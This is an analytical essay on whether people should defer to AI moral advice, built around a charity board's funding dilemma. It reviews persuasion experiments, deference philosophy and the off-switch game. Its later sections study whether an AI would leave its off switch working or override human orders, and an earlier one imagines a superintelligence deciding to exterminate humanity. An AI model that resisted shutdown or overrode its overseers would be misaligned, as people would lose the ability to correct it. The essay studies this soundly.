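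In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read advice on six such dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

In the second experiment, 490 people tried out an AI adviser before it advised them on the laptop dilemma or another everyday one. The researchers had instructed the adviser to be useless for half of them. One participant who asked about lazy teammates got suggestions about interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated this version far below the good one. Yet when both versions gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma, they were about equally persuasive. On average, participants'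 answers moved by 18.5 points.

These participants had just seen the adviser fail badly, yet they still judged its next piece of advice by how it looked. This is worrying if we hope that people will learn from an AI's record.

In the third experiment, with 663 people, the adviser always recommended the selfish option. It gave some participants good reasons, only restated the dilemma to others, and gave the rest absurd reasons: that laptops can become sentient and that aliens reward shrewd sellers. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points toward the selfish option, and advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from it.

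Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. The experiment also allows a more charitable explanation. The main reason for selling online is the extra $100, which participants already knew about, and they may have given this reason more weight once the AI's advice agreed with it, rather than simply taking the AI's word. The researchers also hadn't predicted that bad reasons would backfire, so that result needs repeating.

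If it holds up, people can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. If the AI had told the fund to choose malaria prevention because mosquitoes are an ugly color, the board would rightly distrust the AI, but malaria prevention might still be the better choice. When an argument is silly, people have reason to look for a better one before rejecting its conclusion.

### Group pressure and a reasoning machine

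*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, compared an AI's influence with that of a group. The researchers gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas. Some participants answered alone. Others first heard answers from a group of actors on a video call, from a supposed AI, or from a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against generally accepted moral norms.

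The AI that gave reasons influenced participants significantly more than the AI that only gave answers, and about as much as the human group did. With roughly 40 participants in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the human group and the AI that gave reasons. The AI was also a recording, so participants couldn't question it.

Reasons mattered here but apparently not in the laptop experiment, possibly because people accept a reasonable-looking recommendation without much argument but want a reason before accepting one that seems wrong. In interviews, some participants who heard only the AI's answers dismissed it as soulless or badly trained, while some who heard its reasons thought it knew more about ethics than they did.

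The most useful finding for a board is that many people went along with a human group without believing it, but few did so with the reasoning AI. Participants spoke their answers aloud and also wrote them on a form. In the human group, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with only 2.6 percent with the reasoning AI. A secret ballot could therefore reveal what board members think after a colleague has bullied them, but not what they would have thought before reading the AI's argument.

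Participants may not be able to tell how much the AI influenced them, either. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons agreed that the reasons had been something of a hint but felt that the decision was entirely their own. Venerina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had influenced them.

### Right advice, wrong reasons

People care about an AI's reasons when they choose which adviser to consult. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them advice from three advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. For example, a mother who cares most about her family might have to decide whether to accept a promotion. One adviser would tell her to refuse it and spend the time with her children. Another would also tell her to refuse it,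 but so that she is free to take a bigger job later. The third would tell her to accept it because the money will help her care for her children.

When participants had to say whom they would ask for advice, they chose the last kind of adviser 40 percent of the time, the one that shared both their values and their supposed decision 31 percent, and the one that shared only the decision 29 percent. The researchers inferred the decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the option that the last kind of adviser recommended.

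The preference disappeared when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks. Participants were also more likely to decline to use any adviser as the AI's role grew. They declined in 12 percent of choices about consulting one, 27 percent about letting one draft a message, and 38 percent about letting one act for them.

People's willingness to hear the other side is encouraging, but the study measured whom they wanted to consult, not whether they noticed bad advice. An argument that starts from the board's own values may be especially hard to resist. For example, an AI could tell the members that they should choose malaria prevention because they care about suffering children. This may be a good argument, since the program would presumably save many children, but it would sound almost as convincing if the malaria figures were wrong.

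### Value judgments in real conversations

To learn how often people hand their moral judgment to an AI in ordinary life, which experiments can't show, Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a value judgment distorted if it doesn't fit the person's own deeper values. Those values rarely appear in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a user leaves moral judgments to the AI.

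A model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated this potential on four levels:

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask for the AI's opinion on values but keep the final say |
| Moderate | Users regularly ask the AI to decide what is right, for example whether they are a good person |
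| Severe | Users systematically leave moral judgment to the AI, for example by trusting only its ethical guidance |

Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Typically, a user repeatedly asked who was in the right, and the AI called their partner toxic or told the user to leave, but users rarely pushed back.

The researchers found no value judgment that had clearly been distorted. But they could detect a distortion only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone who hasn't noticed her values shifting won't express any. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and confusing moderate with severe still counts as a match.

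This measure concerns whose judgment a user relies on, not whether that judgment is correct. A user who copies an excellent moral verdict from Claude could count as a severe case, while someone who reaches a cruel verdict alone would not count. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that users would complain about bad value judgments. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Training on such ratings may encourage the behavior.

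### Writing the judgment down first

An intuition that a member forms after reading the AI's argument is not an independent check on it. The AI and the board member each get 80 of 100 choices right. When their mistakes were unrelated, her agreement raised the chance that the AI was right to 94 percent. If she adopts its verdict every time, her agreement leaves that chance at 80 percent. The minutes would still record her vote for malaria prevention as a second judgment, although it only repeated the AI's.

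The members should therefore record their judgments before they see the AI's recommendation. They need the facts first, since a reaction to a choice they don't understand is worth little. The board could ask the AI for its forecasts, such as the 2,000 lives, without a verdict or any argument about values. Each member would then privately write down which proposal she favors, how strongly and, as far as she can tell, why. The AI could still influence the members through its choice of which facts to include and how to describe them.

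Members should be free to revise their first judgments, but a member who does so should note what changed her mind. If she had overlooked that the drug would take the whole $10 million, the AI has corrected a mistake. If she can say only that the argument sounded convincing, her new view adds little to the AI's, and the board should keep both of her judgments on record. Members may also defend their first judgments out of pride, so those should stay anonymous.

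If board members have already read the argument, their objections may still be informative. The experiments suggest that plausible advice pulls people toward agreement, so a member who still objects has resisted some pressure to agree. The board can also ask several people who haven't seen the AI's recommendation to judge the two proposals before telling them what the AI said.

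## Should a person defer to a better moral judge?

Suppose the fund's AI is a better moral judge than the board. It has read everything the members have read and recommends malaria prevention, but they still feel strongly that the five children should get the drug. A client doesn't change the total on a tax return prepared by an excellent accountant just because it feels too high, and it isn't obvious that the members' feeling should count for anything either.

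### Replacing your own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports ignoring the feeling. Suppose two neighbors quarrel over a fence and ask an arbitrator to decide. She weighs both neighbors' reasons and rules for one of them. If the loser then weighs her ruling against his own reasons, he counts those reasons twice, because she has already taken them into account. Raz concluded that an authority's judgment, like her ruling, should replace one's own reasons on the matter. This view is called pre-emption, and Linda Zagzebski later extended it from decisions to beliefs.

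*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out the main argument for pre-emption, which is about accuracy. If an authority reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers. Giving some weight to your own evidence can make you less accurate.

Suppose the AI and a board member each make the same 200 choices between two options. The AI gets 90 percent right, she gets 70 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. We should expect them to disagree in 68 cases, with the AI right in 54 of those and the member right in 14. If she always follows the AI, she will get 180 choices right. If she follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she will gain about 7 correct answers and lose about 27, which leaves her with about 160. Saving her vetoes for the cases she feels most strongly about won't help unless her strong feelings are more accurate than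 her weak ones.

But people may be more accurate than the AI on some subjects. Suppose 12 of the 68 disagreements involve a broken promise, and she is right in 10 of them. If she followed her own view in those 12 cases and the AI's in all the others, she would get 188 right. Pre-emption rules this out, but the total evidence view allows it, because it holds that people should weigh an authority's judgment together with their own reasons.

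Someone who weighs everything correctly can therefore do better than someone who simply obeys. But few people weigh correctly. Most of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did worse than the algorithm, even though they had information it lacked. Even if the total evidence view is right about ideal reasoners, some people would make better decisions by acting as if pre-emption were true.

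### Why Lange rejects pre-emption for AI

Lange defends a total evidence view of AI systems that outperform human experts. He focuses mainly on fields such as medicine and finance, but his reasons also matter for value judgments.

No authority considers everything, and Lange thinks people are especially likely to forget this about an AI. Its reasoning is hard to inspect and its record may be impressive, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. A board member might not mention the director's letter to the five families because she assumes the system has already taken it into account.

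Lange also worries that people won't notice when an AI has become unreliable. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, but he argues that AI systems lack these clear signs of failure. This is truer of a program that labels X-rays than of a chatbot, which can express doubt and contradict itself. However, a chatbot can also sound just as sure when it is wrong as when it is right.

Finally, a person who gives up her own reasons may not gain others. Lange's example is a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case the AI relied on. She has stopped using her own medical reasoning and has no other reasoning to replace it.

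Under Lange's rule, people should normally defer to an AI of proven reliability. But they should hold back or reconsider if the question lies outside the field in which people have tested the AI, if there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making mistakes, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it, or if the user has reasons that it plausibly didn't consider.

This rule gives a bare intuition less influence than the name "total evidence" suggests. If the board's feeling comes from the director's letter and the AI hasn't seen the letter, the fourth condition applies. If the AI has read the letter and considered the idea of a special duty to identified people, the strength of the feeling isn't a reason the AI missed. Under pre-emption, the feeling should not influence the vote, although it could still prompt the members to check that the AI saw all the papers. A total evidence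 view without Lange's list of conditions would weight the feeling by how reliable the members' feelings on such questions have been.

In practice, the board would have to apply Lange's first condition before it reached any of this. Nobody has tested an AI's moral weights against known right answers, and Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. On his view, the board therefore has no duty to defer to a real AI about what the fund owes the children, though this doesn't make the members' own answer more likely to be right.

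### Google Morals

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with moral deference even when the adviser is reliable. Moral deference means accepting a moral conclusion because a trusted source holds it, without seeing for oneself why it is true. *Against Moral Deference* (Covaci, 2019) begins with an imaginary app called Google Morals, an example from the philosopher Robert Howell. A user types in a question, such as whether the pleasure of a steak justifies an animal's suffering, and gets the answer. Most of us would happily rely on an app for directions, but relying on one for moral answers seems wrong.

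The objection applies only to what philosophers call pure moral deference. The board would be deferring in this way if it accepted that the five children have no special claim merely because that was the AI's judgment. The objection does not apply to relying on the AI for facts, such as the estimate of 2,000 lives.

Alison Hills argues that a person who defers in this way may gain moral knowledge but not moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is right and to apply the same reasons to new cases. If the board members vote for malaria prevention only because the AI recommends it, they may not know how to choose next month between five named children and eight strangers.

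An adviser can sometimes provide understanding too. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare two ways of letting a friend know that it is raining. You can tell her, and she relies on your word, or point to the window so that she sees for herself. They want AI moral advisers to work in the second way, chiefly by asking questions, because people who merely follow instructions will be no better at moral decisions when the adviser isn't there.

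Hills's argument gives the board less support than it might seem to. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, points out that people often rely on their own moral intuitions without understanding them either. Most people can't explain why they would divert the trolley but not push the man, and few philosophers think this makes it improper to rely on those intuitions. A board that vetoes the AI because of a feeling it can't explain has no more understanding than a board that defers to it. Either way, the lack of understanding gives the members a reason to think harder before they vote.

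David Enoch defends deference by considering who bears the risk of a mistake. He argues that if relying on a better judge would make you less likely to wrong other people, you may be required to rely on one, for example when deciding whether a war is just. Understanding morality is valuable mostly to the person who understands it. If the board insisted on working everything out for itself and was more likely to choose wrongly as a result, other people would die so that its members could understand morality better.

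Fileva accepts that high stakes can justify deference on moral questions. She defends only a presumption against it, which good reasons can overcome, and she thinks there is no such presumption against deferring on ordinary factual matters.

Others deny that moral testimony differs in principle from ordinary testimony. Paulina Sliwa, and later Daniel Groll and Jason Decker, argue that the usual examples are disturbing because they involve people who shouldn't have needed to ask. A man who has to be told that burning cats for fun is wrong lacks knowledge that any normal adult should have, and so does an adult who has to be told that 2 + 2 = 4. On this view, a sensible person can rely on testimony about hard moral questions just as she relies on it about hard factual ones.

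Fileva replies that we let a friend work out the tip in a restaurant simply because it is convenient, but we expect people to at least try to think through a moral question for themselves. The comparison is a little unfair, because a tip is trivial. We would also be surprised if a patient let a friend choose between two operations just to avoid thinking about them. Part of the difference may therefore come from the question's importance rather than from its being moral.

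Covaci also denies that moral deference is special. She thinks the problem is deferring repeatedly, because each time we defer we miss a chance to practice deliberating, and she finds the same problem in some deference about our own interests. Her view fits the fund's situation well. Deferring once, with thousands of lives at stake, would barely weaken the members' ability to deliberate. If they deferred on every grant for ten years, they might no longer be able to tell when the AI was badly wrong.

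### May the disputed verdict count against the adviser?

So far we have assumed that the AI is the better judge. A real board would have to find this out, and Sarah McGrath asks how anyone could identify a moral expert without an independent check, like looking outside to see whether it is raining. Fileva thinks the difficulty is exaggerated, since most of us know somebody wiser than we are about some moral matters. But we usually think that person is wiser because their past judgments seemed right to us. If so, we may be tempted to trust the AI less because its present verdict seems wrong.

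In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2006) argues that it is usually illegitimate to conclude that someone is a worse judge than you just because they disagree with you. He imagines that you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races. You watch a race together, and you think Horse A won while she thinks Horse B did. Suppose you were entitled to be 70 percent confident that you were right, simply because that is how it looked to you. After 100 such disagreements, you could conclude that you had been right in about 70 of them and were clearly the better judge, without having learned the result of a single race. Elga calls this reasoning absurd, and it would be just as absurd if you really had been the better judge.

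The fund could easily make this mistake if its board records every disagreement as an error by the AI. The files would soon seem to show that the AI is unreliable, when they show only that the AI and the board disagree.

Elga's solution is to set aside your reasoning about the disputed question and ask who would probably be right if the two of you disagreed:

confidence that you are right = the chance you would have given yourself, before considering the question, of being right in a disagreement of this kind

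When two equally good judges disagree, each should be 50 percent confident in the other's verdict. If an adviser is better or worse than you, your confidence in their verdict should likewise match how often they are right when the two of you disagree. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 54 of 68 disagreements, or 79 percent. A member who knew this and nothing else about the case should be 79 percent confident in the AI's verdict, even if it seems clearly wrong to her.

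A person may still consider the circumstances of the disagreement. In an example Elga takes from David Christensen, you and a friend each work out what you owe after a modest dinner. You get $28 and she gets $280. You would normally trust her arithmetic as much as your own, but her answer strikes you as insane. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in a disagreement like that, so you may now favor your own answer. If your answer strikes her as equally insane, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such disputes, you are back to giving your own answer a 50 percent chance of being right.

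A board member can therefore count her outrage at the AI's verdict as evidence against it, but only to the extent that her outrage has been a reliable guide in the past. The fund's record of disputes it has revisited could help show how reliable it has been.

Moral disputes raise a further difficulty because they are rarely about one isolated question. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, whether rights are central to ethics and much else. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. If she also sets aside her views on those questions, too little of her moral outlook remains for there to be any fact about how good a judge she thinks Beth is.

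Elga uses this to explain why his view doesn't force everyone to suspend judgment about everything controversial. But it also means that people will defer mostly to advisers who already share their outlook, so a committed racist could dismiss every decent adviser. The fund's board has less excuse for dismissing the AI, since they agree that deaths are bad, that promises matter and that the 2,000 people count. The board can use these shared views to assess the AI without relying on the disputed claim about the five children.

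Elga (2010) later concedes in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that views like his can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself. For example, if the board defers to the AI about everything, and the AI tells it never to defer to an AI, the board would have to stop deferring because the AI told it to. Elga's remedy is to yield on many matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

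### An AI that endorses torture

The philosopher G. E. Moore answered skeptics about the external world by holding up his hands. He thought he was more certain that he had hands than that every premise in the skeptics' arguments was true. Some philosophers respond the same way to shocking moral claims. If an AI concludes that torturing a prisoner is fine because the video would slightly amuse some viewers, they would say we are more certain that the torture is wrong than we could ever be that the AI is reliable.

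If an AI endorses an act of torture, it can be reasonable to infer that the AI is mistaken, even if it is an excellent moral judge. Suppose it answers 99 percent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Before consulting it, you think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the torture is acceptable. Among 10,000 claims this unlikely, we would expect the AI to endorse about one true claim and 100 false ones. Its endorsement of the torture is therefore about 99 percent likely to be a mistake.

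You reach much the same result if you set the issue aside. Before thinking about torture, you could ask what has probably happened if a normally excellent adviser endorses something that almost everyone, whatever their moral theory, finds monstrous. Most likely it has malfunctioned, misunderstood the question or fallen under somebody else's control. Elga similarly says that he will expect snow if his weather forecaster is confident of it, but will conclude that she is crazy if she is confident that it will rain eggplants. The AI's verdict on torture would likewise be a reason to doubt its other verdicts, including the one about malaria.

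The two approaches differ if the AI finds our view of torture as crazy as we find its view. Elga's rule would then require us to ask who has usually been right in such clashes, and we may have no idea, whereas a Moorean doesn't need to know. The Moorean seems to have the better argument here, for a reason Elga suggests in a footnote. If a friend denies that 1 + 1 = 2, he says, we may not be able to set our own view aside, because it is so closely linked to our basic reasoning. The wrongness of torturing people for trivial gain may be just as basic to our moral reasoning. If we set it aside, it is hard to see how we could still tell a good moral judge from a bad one.

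The danger is that anyone can claim to be certain. A slaveholder could have told an abolitionist that he was surer of his right to own people than of any abolitionist's judgment. The calculation depends on the 1 in 10,000 estimate being accurate, and his estimate would have been wildly wrong. He also had much to gain from being certain, and the people he enslaved didn't share his certainty. Our certainty about torture has better support, since people with very different interests and moral theories share it.

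### An AI that worries about insects

Now suppose the same AI tells us that we badly neglect insects, which people kill in enormous numbers with little thought. Many people would find this ridiculous, and some would take it as another sign that the AI had broken down.

But few of us have good reason to be certain that the claim about insects is wrong. Someone might give it a 20 percent chance of being true before asking the AI. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, its endorsement should raise that to about 96 percent. The AI could therefore change our minds about insects, even though we should disbelieve it about torture.

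We also have reason to listen to the AI if we set aside whether insects deserve moral concern and consider how reliable our own judgment is. People have often judged poorly when they were told that a group they ignored deserved moral concern and they found the idea absurd, as the reactions to Bentham on animals and Mill on women suggest. We also have an interest in dismissing the claim about insects, because taking it seriously could make farming more expensive. Some proposals of this kind really are absurd, so this poor record doesn't prove the AI right, but it does make our sense that the claim is absurd very weak evidence against it.

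The claim also has a factual part. Whether insects can suffer depends partly on their nervous systems and behavior, and the AI may have evidence about these that we lack.

We could accept that we neglect insects without accepting everything the AI might conclude from it. If the AI told the fund to let the 2,000 people die and spend the $10 million on insects, that would be a much stronger claim, and we could reasonably start by giving it a probability much lower than 20 percent.

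In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which includes a fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another total might be off by thousands and look normal until somebody checks it step by step. Raz left open whether an authority's clear mistakes are binding, but pointed out that people can reject them without redoing all the authority's work.

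Endorsing torture for amusement is a clear mistake. If the AI is wrong about insects, its mistake may be serious, but it isn't clear. The same is true of its advice to the fund. Following that advice would let five children die, which looks clearly wrong, but the board's alternative would let 2,000 people die, which looks at least as bad. The board may be right to reject the advice, but not on the grounds that it is clearly mistaken.

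### Superintelligence and the last judge

The problem becomes more extreme if the adviser is far more intelligent than any person. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *principle of epistemic deference*. Under this principle, humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

It is hard to reject the claim that we should defer to a more intelligent system's beliefs. It is less clear that the claim extends to values, because greater intelligence makes a system's moral beliefs more accurate only if there are moral truths. Even if there are, what the system tells us may differ from what it believes. A superintelligence could know what is right and have no interest in doing it or in telling us.

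Some people would refuse to defer even to an honest superintelligence that was right about morality. One critic, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 20*, imagines one that follows the true theory of morality and decides to exterminate us in favor of a worthier species. He thinks we would be entitled to resist, and would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014 or even of 1700. Many people in 1700 accepted slavery, so his preference shows how much he fears the alternative. He doesn't argue that the superintelligence would be mistaken, but a Moorean would, taking its plan to exterminate us as evidence that it had not found the true theory.

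In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should take its goals from what we would want after much more thought. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who hands Fred box A does what he asks without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and to act where the wishes of humanity as a whole would agree. He later recommended this, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

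The AI might work out our wishes wrongly, so Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge. This person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the future the AI was about to create and answer yes or no, but couldn't change any of the details. Yudkowsky thought that adjusting the result to suit oneself would in effect be taking over the world, but merely refusing to go ahead would not.

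Repeated vetoes, however, can let a judge choose the future instead of only stopping a bad one, because she could keep rejecting futures until she got the one she liked best. Yudkowsky suggested allowing the programmers about three tries. Choosing one of three futures gives them at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, only slightly more than the one bit from a single yes or no.

Yudkowsky also saw that the judge might veto a good future, and asked, "But should the past have a veto over the future?" If Americans in 1800 could have seen the year 2000, some would have been horrified that slavery was gone. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He considered it certain that something about a much better future would horrify us too, so a judge who vetoed every future that horrified her would veto all the good ones.

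If the AI is the better judge, Bostrom's principle seems to leave the Last Judge with nothing to do. Her job makes more sense as a way of finding out whether it is. Yudkowsky's general rule was not to trust anything "until you see that it works better than you do", and he wasn't sure that a human judge would be the best way to check. A future full of torture for amusement would be good evidence that something had gone wrong with the AI, but the abandonment of private property, another of his examples, would be much weaker evidence.

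Some cases would be harder to judge. Yudkowsky imagines that the AI gives every infant whatever that infant would want if it were far more intelligent, and that this turns infants into strange minds that never become human. The person judging this outcome sees the weeping parents and reads wise philosophical arguments that it was right. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such a future, but he admits that if he wrote down ten questions like this one, he wouldn't get all ten right.

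## How strong must an objection be to justify a veto?

Suppose a person reviews every recommendation an AI makes and sometimes objects. To work out how often the AI is wrong when she objects, we need three numbers:

- e is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, before she has reacted to it.
- h is her hit rate, the share of wrong recommendations that she objects to.
- f is her false-alarm rate, the share of right recommendations that she objects to.

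Take 1,000 recommendations, and suppose (with invented numbers) that e is 0.05, h is 0.8 and f is 0.2. Fifty recommendations are wrong, and she objects to 40 of them. The other 950 are right, and she objects to 190 of those. So the AI is wrong in only 40 of her 230 objections, or 17 percent, even though she judges 80 percent of recommendations correctly. In general:

p = eh ÷ (eh + (1 − e)f)

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, given that she objects. She should veto when:

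p × loss from following a wrong recommendation > (1 − p) × loss from blocking a right one

In the example, there are 190 mistaken objections for every 40 correct ones. A veto is therefore justified only if following a wrong recommendation does more than 4.75 times as much harm as blocking a right one.

That figure comes from two others. Before she reacts, the odds are 19 to 1 that the AI is right. She is four times as likely to object to a wrong recommendation as to a right one, so her objection divides those odds by four. If a photograph makes her equally likely to object to right and wrong recommendations, her objection leaves the odds at 19 to 1.

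The doctor who worked out a cut-off for ordering a biopsy used the same rule. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) adapts a version that Pauker and Kassirer published almost 50 years earlier. In one example, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6 percent chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her when she needs it would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues doubt it would be, so they would wait. This version is convenient for value judgments because it doesn't require putting a number on either harm.

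### When a veto does more harm than good

An organization also has to decide whether to give someone a veto. Suppose the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, and that following a right recommendation is worth 10, following a wrong one −20, and blocking either 0. Always following the AI then yields an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The table compares this with the averages for three people who veto whenever they object.

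| Policy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | – | – | 4.0 |
| Careful reviewer | 80 percent | 20 percent | 5.6 |
| Jumpy reviewer | 80 percent | 50 percent | 3.2 |
| Jumpy reviewer who misses little | 95 percent | 50 percent | 3.8 |

With a hit rate of 80 percent, a veto is worth having only if the false-alarm rate is below 40 percent. The jumpy reviewer catches as many mistakes as the careful one, but she blocks so many good recommendations that the organization would do better without her.

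The rates in the second and fourth rows come from a mammogram example in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000). A radiologist who acts on weaker suspicions might find 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but also alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. Similarly, a board that decides to be more vigilant will catch more of the AI's mistakes but also block more of its good advice, unless it gets better at telling them apart.

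Giving reviewers more to read can have the same effect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI models reviewed work, half of which was flawed. Showing them a detailed record of how the work was done cut the share of flaws they missed from 1.4 percent to zero, but raised the false alarm rate from 39 to 60 percent. Per 1,000 items, that is 7 more flaws caught and 105 more false alarms, so the record was worth showing only if a missed flaw did more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Linking each piece of evidence to the option it described cut the false alarm rate by up to 32 percentage points.

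### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the veto from the machine's side. A robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is off, the outcome is worth 0 to the person.

The analysis begins with a perfectly rational person, who knows what the action is worth to her and stops the robot exactly when that value is negative. Her hit rate is 100 percent and her false-alarm rate is zero, so the robot never loses by waiting for her decision. With the payoffs in the table, waiting would yield 8 on average instead of 4.

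They then consider a "noisily rational" person, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the action is worth U to her, the chance that she allows it is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

The larger β is, the more random her choices are. With the table's payoffs and β at 10, she would block 88 percent of wrong actions and 27 percent of right ones, for an average value of 5.4. With β at 20, she would block 73 percent of wrong actions and 38 percent of right ones, and the average would fall to 3.9, slightly worse than not asking her. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child a big red off switch.

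The robot's reason to wait therefore depends on how unsure it is and how reliable she is. If it is certain that an action is good, it gains nothing by asking, and it loses something if she might wrongly say no. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is unsure what they want.

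These assumptions fit the fund poorly. The person in the game is deciding what is good for herself, and she knows her own preferences. The fund's decision mostly affects 2,005 other people, so the board has no comparable knowledge unless the right answer depends on the board's own values. A noisily rational person also makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, but the board's feeling about the five children may not change with the number of lives at stake.

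Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which system the code suits. Each combination is equally likely, and the payoffs are:

| User's system | Old code | New code |
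|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which yields 1 on average. The user and the AI do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which yields 1.75. Asking about new code is worthwhile because a mistake could crash the computer and the user knows whether it would. If she could tell the AI which system she has, the AI could decide alone.

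### A machine that is missing a value

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask in *Should Robots be Obedient?* whether a robot should always follow a person's orders, which would include vetoes. They assume that the person knows what she values but doesn't always give the order that serves it best. An obedient robot carries out her mistaken orders. A robot that uses her orders to infer what she values, and then acts on those values, does at least as well on average, and better if she is not perfectly rational.

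This holds only if the robot's model of her is correct. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features she cared about could do worse than an obedient one, while a robot that considered extra, irrelevant features still did better. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but designers should make them err on the side of obedience for now.

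They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

The fund could run a similar check on its own vetoes. Suppose its AI gives no weight to promises, and most of last year's vetoes involved promises. Those vetoes would all look like mistakes under the AI's weights. The pattern suggests that the AI is missing a value, which is a reason to use a higher e when a decision involves a promise. But the check can't show that promises deserve the weight the board gives them, because Milli and colleagues take the person's values as given.

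### Shared mistakes and shared evidence

A reviewer who shares the AI's mistakes has a lower hit rate. The careful reviewer in the table was wrong about 20 of every 100 recommendations, and her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. If 12 of her 20 mistakes were also the AI's, as in the earlier example of shared mistakes, she would object to only 8 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations and to 8 of its 80 right ones.

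Her objections are still correct half the time, so each deserves as much weight as before. But she catches half as many mistakes, and the value of her veto falls from 5.6 to 4.8.

People can also overrate an objection or an agreement by counting the same evidence twice, as Moehring's radiologists did. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both do, the chance rises to 83.1 percent when they used separate evidence but stays at 6.5 percent when they used the same evidence.

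The same arithmetic applies when several board members object. In the first example, one member's objection meant a 17 percent chance that the AI was wrong. If a second, equally reliable member objects for unrelated reasons, the chance rises to 46 percent. But if both are reacting to the photograph of the five children, it stays at 17 percent, no matter how many other members object for the same reason.

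Amin and colleagues work out when this kind of double-counting makes an AI's advice harmful. If a person already has less than half of the AI's information, the advice improves her estimates on average, even if she wrongly treats it as independent of her own evidence. If she has more than half, advice from a weak AI makes her estimates worse.

Suppose a person already has two-thirds of the AI's information but doesn't allow correctly for that overlap, and her own evidence is as informative as her background knowledge. In one model, the AI's advice helps her only if its evidence is at least two-thirds as strong as hers. Once its evidence is about 1.1 times as strong, she would do better to copy its answer. If she allowed correctly for the overlap, seeing the advice would never leave her worse off. These results are theoretical, and nobody knows how much a board's moral considerations overlap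 with an AI's. Board members can still list what each of them saw before they count their votes as separate evidence.

### Recommendations that win a large search

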